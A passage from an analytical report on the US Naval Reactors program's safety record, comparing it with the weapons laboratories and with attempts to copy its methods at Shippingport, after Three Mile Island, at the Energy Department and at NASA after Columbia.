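The Navy has taken samples at both wrecks several times, and the latest survey that Mueller and colleagues list was in 1998. The samples contained no sign of radioactivity from the reactor fuel. They did contain cobalt-60 from the coolant systems, at less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the mud. Both reactors therefore released some radioactive material, but the official claim is still true because the amounts were too small to do any known harm.

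### Leaks, old buildings and false records

In August 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including in Japanese ports. The Navy estimated that the leak released a tiny amount of radioactivity, less than a millionth of a curie in total. The leak matters mainly because it went unnoticed for so long.

The laboratory sites have a much larger problem. Houston, the current director, told the Senate in April 2026 that Naval Reactors had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for inactive buildings that it must remove. Cleanup is under way at all four laboratory sites. Some of the contamination at Knolls came from research on extracting plutonium in the early 1950s, which was not naval work. Naval Reactors has also completely cleaned up its former prototype site at Windsor, Connecticut, which it released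 in 2006 for any future use.

Dishonesty by trained operators is more worrying than small leaks, because the program relies on accurate records. In 2007 an inspection found that sailors on the Navy submarine *Hampton* had skipped daily checks of the reactor water's chemistry for more than a month and then falsified the logs. These checks help prevent corrosion. The Navy removed the submarine's captain.

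In February 2014 the Navy announced that it had found cheating among senior sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. They had been sharing answers to the exams that qualified them as instructors. Investigators implicated 78 sailors and concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy learned of it when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it, so the audits had evidently missed it.

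It is hard to say whether such lapses have become more or less common. Mueller and colleagues explain that the program kept broadening its definition of a "radiological incident" to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This is a sensible way to keep people alert, but it means outsiders can't use the number of incidents to identify a trend. Mueller and colleagues offer a more stable test, whether anyone received 10 rem or more in a single event, and nobody ever has. But this test can miss serious lapses, because a crew could come close to damaging a reactor without anyone receiving a measurable dose.

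### How safe do 7,700 reactor-years prove it to be?

A record without accidents can rule out a high accident rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Suppose that accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year. The chance of having none in *T* reactor-years is then *e*^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 percent:

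*e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ *T*

With 7,700 reactor-years, *r* is about 0.00039, or one accident every 2,600 reactor-years. For the program's 97 reactors, that rate would mean one accident about every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to prove it.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate has been the same since the 1950s. If reactors have become safer, the early years make today's risk look too high. If crews or equipment have got worse, the long record makes it look too low.
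- Accidents are independent. A shared flaw in one reactor design could affect many ships at once.
- Every reactor-year carries similar risk. In reality, warship reactors spend much of their time in port or at low power.
- The program has recognized and reported every accident.

American commercial nuclear power has had one partial meltdown of a large water-cooled plant, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the same rate, naval reactors would still have had about a one-in-five chance of getting through 7,700 reactor-years without such an accident. The naval record is therefore good evidence that Naval Reactors is not dangerously careless, but much weaker evidence that it is safer than a well-regulated commercial industry.

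### What happened to other military reactors

The US Army ran its own reactor program, which built eight small plants, mainly to supply power at remote bases. On January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the control-rod drives at one of them, SL-1 in Idaho. One man had to lift the central rod about 4 inches by hand but, for unknown reasons, raised it about 20. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three.

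SL-1 could start a chain reaction with only its central rod withdrawn. The rule taught at the Bettis school, that a reactor must shut down even with one rod stuck out, would probably have prevented the accident. Combustion Engineering, which operated SL-1, was also running the Windsor laboratory for Naval Reactors at the time. It was therefore working for two customers with different requirements, which is some of the best evidence that the customer mattered. But SL-1 was also a cheap boiling-water reactor for small crews at isolated sites, so the customer wasn't the only difference.

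The Soviet Navy used pressurized-water reactors, as the US Navy did, and had several fatal accidents with them. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost coolant at sea, and its plant had no backup cooling system. Crew members built one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In August 1985, just after workers refueled the submarine K-431 near Vladivostok, a crane lifted the reactor lid too far with the control rods attached. The resulting explosion killed ten people.

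These accidents show that central control alone isn't enough, because few governments were more centralized than the Soviet one. Rickover could delay a ship until he was satisfied with its reactor, while Soviet designers and shipyards worked under intense pressure to meet deadlines.

The Royal Navy has had no publicly known reactor accident either, though it has had serious faults. In 2000 the submarine *Tireless* developed a leak in its reactor cooling system and spent about a year under repair in Gibraltar. In 2012 operators of a British prototype in Scotland detected radioactivity in the cooling water from a tiny break in the fuel's covering, and the government did not tell Parliament until 2014. Britain relies on Rolls-Royce for reactor design and has a separate nuclear safety regulator inside its defense ministry. Its record suggests that a navy can operate reactors safely without an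 exact copy of Rickover's office, but it is weaker evidence than the American record because the British fleet is much smaller and began with an American reactor.

### What explains the record?

The Department of Energy attributes the safety record to personal responsibility, technical knowledge, training and auditing. Williams, who heads the agency that houses Naval Reactors, calls the record "a direct outgrowth of Rickover's perfectionism". Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the organization whose performance they explain.

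Good evidence supports central technical control. At Mare Island, Rickover's authority determined which welds the shipyard replaced, and SL-1 lacked a protection that Naval Reactors taught as a basic rule. Both cases concern design and construction, but control from Washington probably does less to help a crew with a sudden problem at sea.

Training must matter too, because even a well-designed plant needs competent operators, but the cheating at Charleston makes it harder to judge how much training contributes. No reactor accident followed seven years of compromised exams, either because other training and supervision made up for them or because the exams were less important than the program believed.

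Naval reactors also tolerate faults and errors fairly well. They are smaller than commercial plants and surrounded by cooling water, and their power tends to fall when they overheat. K-19 and K-431 had some of these advantages but had reactor accidents anyway, so the advantages can't be the main explanation. They may still be necessary, since inspection could not have made the *Seawolf*'s sodium-cooled plant as easy to repair as a water-cooled one.

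Money made the other methods possible. Replacing sound welds along with cracked ones, building prototypes and training every operator on a real reactor are all expensive, and the Navy had no competitor that could undercut it by skipping them. An organization with less money might adopt the same written procedures but skip steps in practice. The Army wanted cheap reactors, so the comparison with it supports money as an explanation almost as well as it supports central control.

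A large reactor accident would be very difficult to keep secret, because it would contaminate a ship full of sailors, and foreign governments such as Japan's take their own radiation measurements when American nuclear ships visit. Secrecy could much more easily hide a near miss at sea or a design weakness that has not yet caused harm.

Outside reviewers have checked part of the safety record. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studied radiation control at Portsmouth, the shipyard that Rickover had criticized in a private report five years earlier. It judged the yard's dose records complete and the chance of unreported accidents extremely small. In 1991, after a 14-month review, GAO concluded that the naval laboratories measured and reported doses accurately, and that their reported doses were generally lower than those at commercial plants and other Energy Department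 sites.

GAO reviewed the program's Energy Department facilities on shore, where it could compare records, instruments and practices. Its findings therefore don't cover how crews ran reactors at sea. A 14-month review also can't measure the chance of an accident that might happen once in several decades. To estimate that chance, reviewers would need the detailed safety analyses, a full list of near misses, and enough expertise to find mistakes in them.

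### High reliability or normal accidents?

Sociologists disagree about whether any organization can keep running such technology safely indefinitely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and faults spread too quickly to stop. He included nuclear plants among these systems. Adding backup equipment may not help much, because it makes the system more complicated.

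Perrow also thought that such systems need two conflicting kinds of management, which an organization can't fully provide together. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, but the system also needs strict rules and central control because faults spread quickly.

Around the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley were studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Their cases included air traffic control and flight operations on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to report mistakes. Authority also shifted in busy periods. Officers gave orders in the usual way when things were calm, but junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. This partly answers Perrow, because the same crew could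 be centralized at one moment and decentralized at the next.

Naval Reactors has many of the same habits, such as written dissent and inspectors whose reports bypass their superiors. But the Berkeley researchers studied flight decks, where crews launch and recover aircraft many times a day and soon learn from small errors. A reactor crew gets almost no practice with real accidents. The researchers also chose organizations that were already succeeding, so they could not easily tell which habits caused the success.

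In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the control of American nuclear weapons to test both theories. He found many near misses that official accounts had played down, and he thought Perrow's theory explained them better. Nobody has published a comparable study of near misses in the nuclear fleet.

The *Thresher* fits Perrow's theory well. By the Navy's account, a leak in one pipe disabled electrical equipment, the reactor and the engines within minutes, and then ice blocked the emergency system. The steam-valve rule shows the conflict he described, since engineers ashore had written a sensible procedure that could leave a crew without power when they needed it most. But the Navy learned from the loss and created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies submarine hulls and seawater systems. No submarine with that certification has sunk, and the *Scorpion* had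 not received the full set of changes. SUBSAFE also relies on written proof and repeated audits, but it belongs to the ordinary Navy command that builds and maintains ships, not to Naval Reactors.

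## Comparison with the weapons laboratories

The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are the closest thing to a control group for Naval Reactors. Like Bettis and Knolls, they are government-owned, contractor-operated sites that once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. Both groups are now part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), though its Administrator has little authority over Naval Reactors.

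### What went wrong

In the 1990s American officials began to suspect that China had obtained secrets of the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. A House committee reported in May 1999 that China had stolen information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never showed that he had given China anything. He had copied weapons-design programs onto portable tapes, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. That year two hard drives with nuclear secrets also disappeared from Los Alamos and later turned up. A presidential adviser complained that the Energy Department had done little about his panel's warnings, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

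A safety failure at Los Alamos is easier to compare with Naval Reactors' methods. In February 2014 a drum of the laboratory's radioactive waste burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository stayed closed for almost three years. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. Experts had recommended an inorganic absorbent, but the written procedure called for an organic one. At Naval Reactors, engineers from several sections would have had to agree in writing to a change of material like this, and one of them might well have noticed the mistake.

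The worst cost overrun is at Y-12, a production plant in the same complex, in Tennessee. In December 2024 NNSA approved a new estimate of $10.35 billion for the plant's Uranium Processing Facility. According to GAO, that was an increase of nearly $4 billion, and full operation was delayed by eight years. NNSA partly blamed poor work by the contractor and late warning of the overruns. Naval Reactors also depends on the facility, which will process uranium for naval fuel.

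### What the inquiries concluded

After the W88 affair, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Its report (1999) praised the Energy Department's science but called the department's record on secrecy the worst the board's members had ever encountered. The board thought the evidence of espionage was plausible but inconclusive. It was much surer that the department had too many layers of management for anyone to be clearly responsible for security.

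Sandia answered to a local office of about 55 officials. That office answered to a field office in Albuquerque with about 1,300, and several offices in Washington also monitored Sandia's contracts. The Los Alamos office had about 70 people, almost the same as the 68 Naval Reactors had at Bettis in 1980, so the number of officials on site can't explain the difference in control. The officials at Bettis reported directly to the director of Naval Reactors, while those at Los Alamos had Albuquerque and Washington above them.

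The board's detailed example of a good customer was the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys spy satellites. The office managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers and usually kept only one or two people at its largest contractors. The findings list Naval Reactors as $0.7 billion of the department's weapons-related budget. The board's work is therefore good evidence for a short line of command, but not for Naval Reactors' large field offices.

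The board gave Congress a choice between a fully independent agency and a semi-autonomous one inside the Energy Department. Congress chose the second and created NNSA. A witness in Brookings' *Hearing on Restructuring the Department of Energy* had warned that reorganizing headquarters might not solve the problems in the field.

Fifteen years later, another panel thought that warning had come true. It was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. At a March 2014 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), Augustine said that the NNSA "experiment" had failed. He and Mies said that too many people in the agency could stop important work, and that others often overturned the decisions of the people responsible for it. But Augustine called the performance of Naval Reactors, a part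 of the same agency, "world-class".

Neither man was neutral. Mies had spent his career in nuclear submarines, and Augustine's former company had run Knolls and was still running Sandia. But Augustine's ties gave him as much reason to favor the weapons laboratories as to favor Naval Reactors.

Augustine (2016) told Congress that the panel's final report, in November 2014, was unanimous. Its main structural proposal, described in Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*, would have undone much of what Congress did in 1999. The two panels found similar faults but recommended nearly opposite structures. This suggests that the agency's place in the government matters less than how its officials behave, and Augustine thought the fundamental problems were more cultural than organizational.

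By one count, more than 50 critical studies had appeared by 2019, according to the National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019). The National Academies later assessed what the department and NNSA did from 2015 to 2020 in response to the 2014 panel.

### How the two groups differ

| | Naval laboratories | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The Navy | The Defense Department, NNSA's own programs, the State Department, intelligence agencies and Homeland Security |
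| Test of the product | Nearly 100 reactors in ships and training plants | No nuclear explosion since 1992; computer models, experiments and inspection of old warheads |
| Government managers | A director with an eight-year term, and engineers who train within the program | Energy secretaries who stayed about two and a half years on average, up to 1999 |
| Line of command | Field office to director | Local office, regional field office and several headquarters offices, as of 1999 |
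| Work | Engineering one kind of machine | Weapons design, plus research in physics, materials and computing |

Having several customers seems to have done the weapons laboratories less harm than one might expect. Mies testified that most of their other customers appeared satisfied, and that the trouble was mainly with the Defense Department, the most important one. In one case, a joint council of the Defense and Energy departments approved a long-term plan for the warhead stockpile, but Augustine said NNSA reported within a month that it could not carry out the plan. Such a reversal would be less likely under Naval Reactors' single director.

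The difference in tenure probably matters more. Naval Reactors and the weapons laboratories both answered to the energy secretary, and nine people held that post in 22 years. But Naval Reactors had only four directors in the same period, so its policies did not depend on who was secretary. The weapons laboratories lacked this continuity. A task force proposed security reforms in 1990, but they mostly lapsed when a new administration arrived two years later. A deputy secretary drew up a new list of reforms in 1996, and the department dropped it after he left.

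Long tenure would be less valuable without a way to find out who was right. If a reactor pump is badly designed, a crew will probably discover it within a few years, but a warhead designer may retire without learning whether a doubtful judgment was correct. The weapons laboratories take warheads apart and test many of the components, but they can't test a whole weapon as it would be used.

### Did Naval Reactors do better?

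The two groups are hard to compare on safety. A count of reactor accidents means little for a laboratory that mostly handles plutonium and explosives. Injury rates would be a fairer measure, and the Department of Energy reports that rates at the naval laboratories and prototypes are about a quarter of those in general industry. But general industry includes factories and building sites, so any laboratory should have lower rates.

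The weapons laboratories' failures are also easier to see. The safety board on which John Crawford served keeps inspectors at Los Alamos and publishes their reports, which cover even fairly small problems. Congress left naval facilities out of the board's jurisdiction, so part of the gap in reputation may come from publicity.

Naval Reactors has had a serious security failure of its own. Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer who worked for the program, smuggled out secret pages about the Virginia-class reactor over several years, and the program's security did not catch him. In 2020 he offered the pages to a foreign government, which passed his letter to the FBI.

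Construction costs are the best basis for comparing Naval Reactors with the weapons laboratories, because both build nuclear facilities through contractors under the same agency. The cost evidence is unfavorable to Naval Reactors.

### The spent-fuel facility in Idaho

Naval Reactors is building a plant in Idaho to unload, prepare and package used fuel from ships. The existing plant is more than 60 years old and cannot take full-length aircraft carrier fuel, which is accumulating in temporary storage. Officials expect the backlog to last until the early 2040s.

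The approved cost has risen in four steps since construction began in 2018, from $1.69 billion to $2.06 billion, $2.33 billion, $3 billion and, in May 2025, $4.53 billion. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the latest figure and moves completion to late fiscal 2031. The department requested $692 million for the project for fiscal 2027, or 29 percent of its request for Naval Reactors.

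The two main buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility, whose costs ENR's *GAO Finds Mounting Costs, Years-Long Delays Across NNSA Nuclear Projects* reports, did better by this measure:

| Project | First approved cost | Latest cost | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval spent-fuel facility | $1.69 billion | $4.53 billion | 169% | About 6 years |
| Uranium plant, main building | $4.7 billion | $7.45 billion | 59% | About 6 years |
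| Uranium plant, salvage building | $1.18 billion | $2.25 billion | 91% | About 6 years |

The table somewhat understates the uranium plant's cost growth, because the plant's expected cost had already multiplied before NNSA approved a first figure. In 2012 its designers found that the equipment would not fit in the building. Still, the naval project's record since 2018 is worse. In February 2026 GAO put the total overrun on NNSA's major projects at $4.8 billion. That total must exclude the Idaho facility, since the two uranium buildings alone account for $3.8 billion of it. The Idaho facility's overrun is about $2.8 billion, more than half of GAO's total for the other projects.

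Some of the causes were outside Naval Reactors' control. Fluor blamed a shortage of construction firms in 2019, then the pandemic and unexpected ground conditions. But much of the later trouble came from bad work. GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024) describes a concrete foundation that cracked and needed repair, and a work stoppage of about four months in 2022. Fluor had warned in April 2020 that the construction subcontractor was slow to correct its mistakes. It complained of much the same thing in September 2023, when some corrections were two years late.

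Naval Reactors' exemptions made it easier to leave these problems to the contractor. The Energy Department requires an independent study of the causes when a large project exceeds its approved cost. Naval Reactors is allowed to follow its own version of the department's rules, which did not include that requirement. Naval Reactors relied on Fluor's explanations, signed by the company's project managers. Officials told GAO that they oversaw the contractors closely instead of bringing in outsiders. NNSA accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but maintained that it had already done the independent reviews, and GAO disagreed.

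This is a surprising lapse for an organization that would not let a field representative rewrite his own assistants' reports. The most likely explanation is that headquarters knows much more about reactors than about buildings. Several layers of contractors also separated it from the work. It had hired Fluor, Fluor hired Jacobs to manage construction, and Jacobs used other companies to pour the concrete. The department published the rising cost in its budget requests, but the exemptions allowed Naval Reactors to go without an outside explanation for it.

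A second Idaho facility, for examining used fuel, will show whether Naval Reactors has learned from the first. Its current cost estimate is $3.23 billion, within a range of $1.63 billion to $5 billion.

Naval Reactors may also be an expensive manager of demolition and cleanup. It estimated that one body of this work at its four laboratory sites would cost $5.8 billion. According to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 19*, the Energy Department's cleanup office expects to do the work for about $1 billion and finish 15 years sooner, though most of that saving is still a forecast.

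### The case for leaving scientists alone

Defenders of the weapons laboratories argue that close direction would damage the scientific judgment the country needs from them. In Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12*, John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, contrasts the military's discipline and chain of command with a weapons culture that put scientific excellence above everything else. The laboratories responded to the military's requirements but were independent of it.

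That independence is useful because the three laboratory directors must tell the government each year whether the warheads are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. If they are wrong, no test explosion will reveal it. If headquarters controlled their designs, budgets and careers, the directors might tell it what it wanted to hear. Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's work, and a powerful director at headquarters who favored one design could weaken that competition.

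Recruitment is another concern, because many weapons scientists come for the chance to do open research. Even the 1999 board, which was furious about security, wanted visits by foreign scientists to continue. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the time that when senators worried a separate agency would harm the laboratories' other research, board chairman Warren Rudman replied that this was why the agency should stay inside the Energy Department.

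The argument is strong for judgments about warheads that nobody can test, but much weaker for storing hard drives or packing waste, where the right procedure is usually known and following it has little to do with scientific freedom. Naval Reactors requires its laboratories to report dissent in writing, which shows that close direction doesn't have to silence people, though this requirement works better when a test can later prove the dissenter right.

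The government still controls the weapons laboratories, though not in the way Naval Reactors controls its own. Mies said that a trusting partnership with the government had become adversarial, with detailed checks on compliance.

### What a government can choose

Naval Reactors has long tenure, a short line of command, trained engineers and a single director for two departments. A government could give a weapons program the same features, since none of them depends on the product being a reactor.

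The government can also choose how to treat failure. In July 2012 three protesters broke into Y-12 and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Augustine, who helped investigate, said the government fired the contractor, but as far as he could discover, the government employees involved either moved to equivalent jobs or faced no action.

The ban on nuclear tests is a national policy that no manager can change, and open-ended research is part of the weapons laboratories' purpose. The laboratories could be limited to one customer, but this would hurt other agencies that rely on their expertise. They also suffered when politicians lost interest in them after the Cold War, and by 2014 more than half of NNSA's facilities were over 40 years old. The Navy kept sending its submarines to sea, so neglect of their reactors would have been obvious much sooner.

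Naval Reactors' engineers now rarely design a new plant, which is a milder version of a problem at the weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy puts the gap between the last submarine propulsion plant design and the next at 22 years, the longest in the program's history, and warns that designers could lose skills that would be hard to rebuild. To keep them in practice, the department plans to put some of the next submarine's technology into a future group of Virginia-class boats.

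## Attempts to apply the method outside the Navy

Rickover and his admirers have tried to apply his methods to civilian power stations, the Energy Department's nuclear sites and the space shuttle. The first attempt had the best chance of success because Naval Reactors ran it.

### Shippingport

Many people at the Atomic Energy Commission did not want Rickover to build a civilian power station. Duncan writes that they expected him to leave industry little to do, and to be impossible to remove once he was involved. In 1953 the commission still gave him the job of building one, at Shippingport. Under a 1954 contract, Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh electric company, provided the site, built the turbine side, paid $5 million toward the reactor and ran the station. The commission owned the reactor, and Bettis designed it.

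The contract put Duquesne in charge as soon as the generator was ready to connect to the grid. In September 1957 Lawton Geiger, the commission's manager in Pittsburgh, told the company this was too early, because nobody would yet have tested the reactor at different power levels. Duquesne's chairman, Philip Fleger, resented the suggestion that his company could not be trusted. A reactor accident at Windscale, England, in October helped Rickover's case, because British investigators partly blamed the operators' judgment.

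By December 9 Fleger had agreed that Duquesne would shut the reactor down if either side saw a safety problem during the tests. On December 17, with the turbine already up to speed, Rickover stopped the start-up and demanded that a government representative with the authority to order a shutdown be in the control room at all times. Duquesne's staff feared that such a person would ignore their customers' need for power. They accepted this when the job went to Lieutenant Commander Donald Iselin, whom both sides trusted, and the arrangement lasted for the rest of the contract, about 25 years.

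By 1982 five men took turns on this watch. Most were serving or former enlisted sailors who had run reactors at sea, and each had passed an eight-hour written exam and an oral exam in Washington. The man on duty could not do any other work, even updating a manual, and could leave the control room only under an approved emergency procedure. Rickover banned first names and jokes, and had shifts arranged so that representatives did not always work with the same operators.

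The representatives used their power only twice, both times in 1958. On March 15 one thought Duquesne was cooling the reactor too quickly, and on June 10 one intervened until the company corrected faults in the nuclear instruments. Rickover took this record as proof that the watch was no burden on a well-run station. The record is weaker evidence that the watch prevented accidents, because the operators may have been careful only when watched, or good enough not to need watching. Some of Rickover's engineers thought he gave the representatives too much credit and the station's design too little.

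Shippingport showed that an ordinary utility could work under Naval Reactors, but not that it could adopt the same discipline on its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed a new core for the station in 1976 and found the plan safe on condition that Naval Reactors kept rigid control of design, construction, training and operation. John McCone, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, had toured the station in 1958 and admired the work, but he thought the methods were so elaborate and expensive that industry was unlikely to adopt them.

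Rickover came close to building a second, much larger station, for California's water project. Its core was meant to last about ten years, roughly three times as long as a commercial core. Fuel tests had gone poorly, but nearly all the engineers at a meeting at Bettis in April 1965 recommended going ahead. Rickover overruled them and told the state within a week that he could not meet its schedule. The decision was probably right, but he gave up his best chance to set standards for large civilian plants.

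### A copy inside the commission

Milton Shaw, who had managed the reactor project for the carrier *Enterprise*, made the most complete copy of Naval Reactors. In the 1960s civilian plants were running late and over budget, and the commission put Shaw in charge of its reactor development. He set up a close imitation of the naval office and staffed it partly from that office, according to the Naval Submarine League's *The Influence of Nautilus and Naval Nuclear Power on Civilian Nuclear Power* (2004), a talk by an admirer of Rickover. He canceled many projects and concentrated the money on a breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal.

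Shaw controlled the commission's research but had no regulatory power over commercial plants. He circulated the engineering standards from Shippingport and the quality rules from the *Enterprise*, but companies tended to see standards as a means of government control. Even the commission's regulators resisted, and one commissioner had to insist that a quality standard be binding.

The results were poor. Shaw resigned in 1973 after the commission took away part of his responsibilities. His main test reactor started up years late and cost several times its first estimate, and Congress stopped paying for the demonstration breeder in 1983. Shaw had copied Rickover's organization but used it to develop reactors cooled by sodium, which Rickover had given up, so the failure is at least as much evidence against the technology as against the management.

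### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. They cut the flow partly because their training had taught them not to let the tank that controls the system's pressure fill completely with water. All four men on shift had trained in the nuclear Navy, but they evidently still needed good training for the plant they were running.

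The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, was also a weak customer. It split decisions among the parent company and its subsidiaries. Some utilities at the time relied heavily on their suppliers and the regulator for expertise.

Rickover testified to Congress in May 1979, and 84 of the 112 pages of *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy* deal with how the Navy trains its operators. He also repeatedly urged legislators and utilities to put a competent, independent person in every control room, as at Shippingport. When a senator asked him in 1982 whether civilian reactors could be operated safely, he answered "Absolutely, sir," according to Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*.

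Duncan lists three qualities that Rickover wanted in the person on watch: competence, independence and authority. The reforms after the accident divided these qualities among different people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every shift to have an engineer who advised the operators, but this engineer worked for the utility. The commission also stationed its own inspectors at every site. They were independent, but they did not watch the control room around the clock. An inspector who wanted a shutdown had to persuade the company or the commission.

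The utilities themselves responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in late 1979. Its first chief executive was Wilkinson, the first captain of the *Nautilus*, as the American Nuclear Society's *Honoring Dennis Wilkinson on the 106th anniversary of his birth* recounts. Zack Pate, who led it later, had commanded nuclear submarines and been a special assistant to Rickover, according to the Naval Submarine League.

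The institute inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* describes a schedule that covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. The institute grades the plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, but keeps its reports confidential. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The institute has no power to approve a reactor's design, so it relies on embarrassment, financial pressure and the fear that one company's accident will ruin them all.

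This pressure can work slowly. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the managers did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left.

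Plant performance has improved a lot. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and have stayed around 90 percent since. Sudden automatic shutdowns, a better measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990.

In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, industry leaders credit self-regulation for the change. They are not neutral, and there were other causes. Federal rules became much stricter after the accident. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, linked a 10 percent gain in operating performance to the sale of plants to competitive companies from the late 1990s. But automatic shutdowns fell mostly before those sales, so much of that fall was probably due to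 the institute and the stricter rules.

The institute's inspectors and the federal regulator still missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure.

Other industries have since tried to copy the institute. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation. The oil industry created one in 2011 but put it inside its main lobbying organization. The nuclear institute is still growing and accepted its first advanced-reactor company in July 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

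### Watkins and his inspection teams

James Watkins, a retired admiral and nuclear submariner who had served on Rickover's staff, became energy secretary in March 1989. That June, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, the Energy Department's plutonium plant near Denver, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Within weeks Watkins announced that "Tiger Teams" of specialists would inspect the department's sites. By 1992 the teams had visited 35 sites.

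Watkins had power that Shaw and the institute lacked, because he controlled the department's budget and contracts. He based more than half of the contractors' performance fees on environment, safety and health. Rocky Flats got a new operator. In 1990 the department also issued detailed rules on logbooks, shift changes and following procedures. These drew on the institute's guidelines, so naval habits reached the weapons complex partly through the electric utilities.

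The teams exposed many real hazards, but scientists complained that the inspectors gave trivial paperwork faults the same attention as serious dangers. Inspections also could not quickly fix old plants. The department spent years preparing a reactor at Savannah River, South Carolina, to resume making tritium for weapons. In December 1991 a heat exchanger there leaked tritium into the river, and the reactor ran only briefly afterward.

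Watkins left in January 1993. A team that spent a few weeks at a site could not replace engineers who followed the work every day. The department still had too few of those engineers when Crawford wrote in 1996.

In 2003 the Department of Energy's safety board was still asking Naval Reactors how it supervised dangerous work. According to the department's *Meeting Summary* (2003), the board observed that the department was owner, customer and regulator at the same time, and that these roles sometimes competed. Naval Reactors combines much the same roles, so the combination alone can't explain the department's trouble.

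### NASA after *Columbia*

NASA began studying the Navy's methods before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. The head of NASA wrote to the Navy secretary in July 2002, and a joint team formed in August, according to SpaceNews' *NASA and the U.S. Navy signed a Memorandum of Agreement*. On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage.

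The joint team's report, which NASA published that July, compares how the two programs handled their requirements. NASA set shuttle requirements as difficult goals and expected to miss some, so the program manager regularly signed waivers. Naval Reactors set requirements it thought it could meet and allowed very few exceptions. The shuttle program's engineering and safety directors could advise the manager or appeal to their superiors, but could not veto his decision.

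The report also shows that Naval Reactors had studied the 1986 loss of NASA's shuttle *Challenger* more systematically than NASA had. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory had taught a three-hour seminar on the accident to more than 5,000 people in the naval program. NASA had no regular required training on safety decisions.

The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident praised Naval Reactors and recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements, decide on all waivers and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. But the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for schedule as well as safety. NASA's team noted that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like the Navy's management of the rest of a submarine, where a program manager needs the agreement of a separate chief engineer. The team warned that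 each additional veto would make the program manager less accountable.

Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of Naval Reactors, described his organization's practices to a House committee but did not prescribe a solution for NASA (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2003). NASA and the Navy easily arranged some cooperation, agreeing in December 2003 to take part in each other's engineering investigations.

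NASA took longer to establish technical authority and changed who held it along the way. In 2005 it gave the authority to the agency's chief engineer, who appointed specialists to approve decisions in their subjects. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved most of it to the engineering departments of NASA's field centers, with parallel authorities for safety and crew health. The authorities' funding did not come from the programs they checked, but the centers still depended on those programs for much of their work.

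The new system was soon tested. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. The experts could object openly, but the person at the top made the decision, much as at Naval Reactors.

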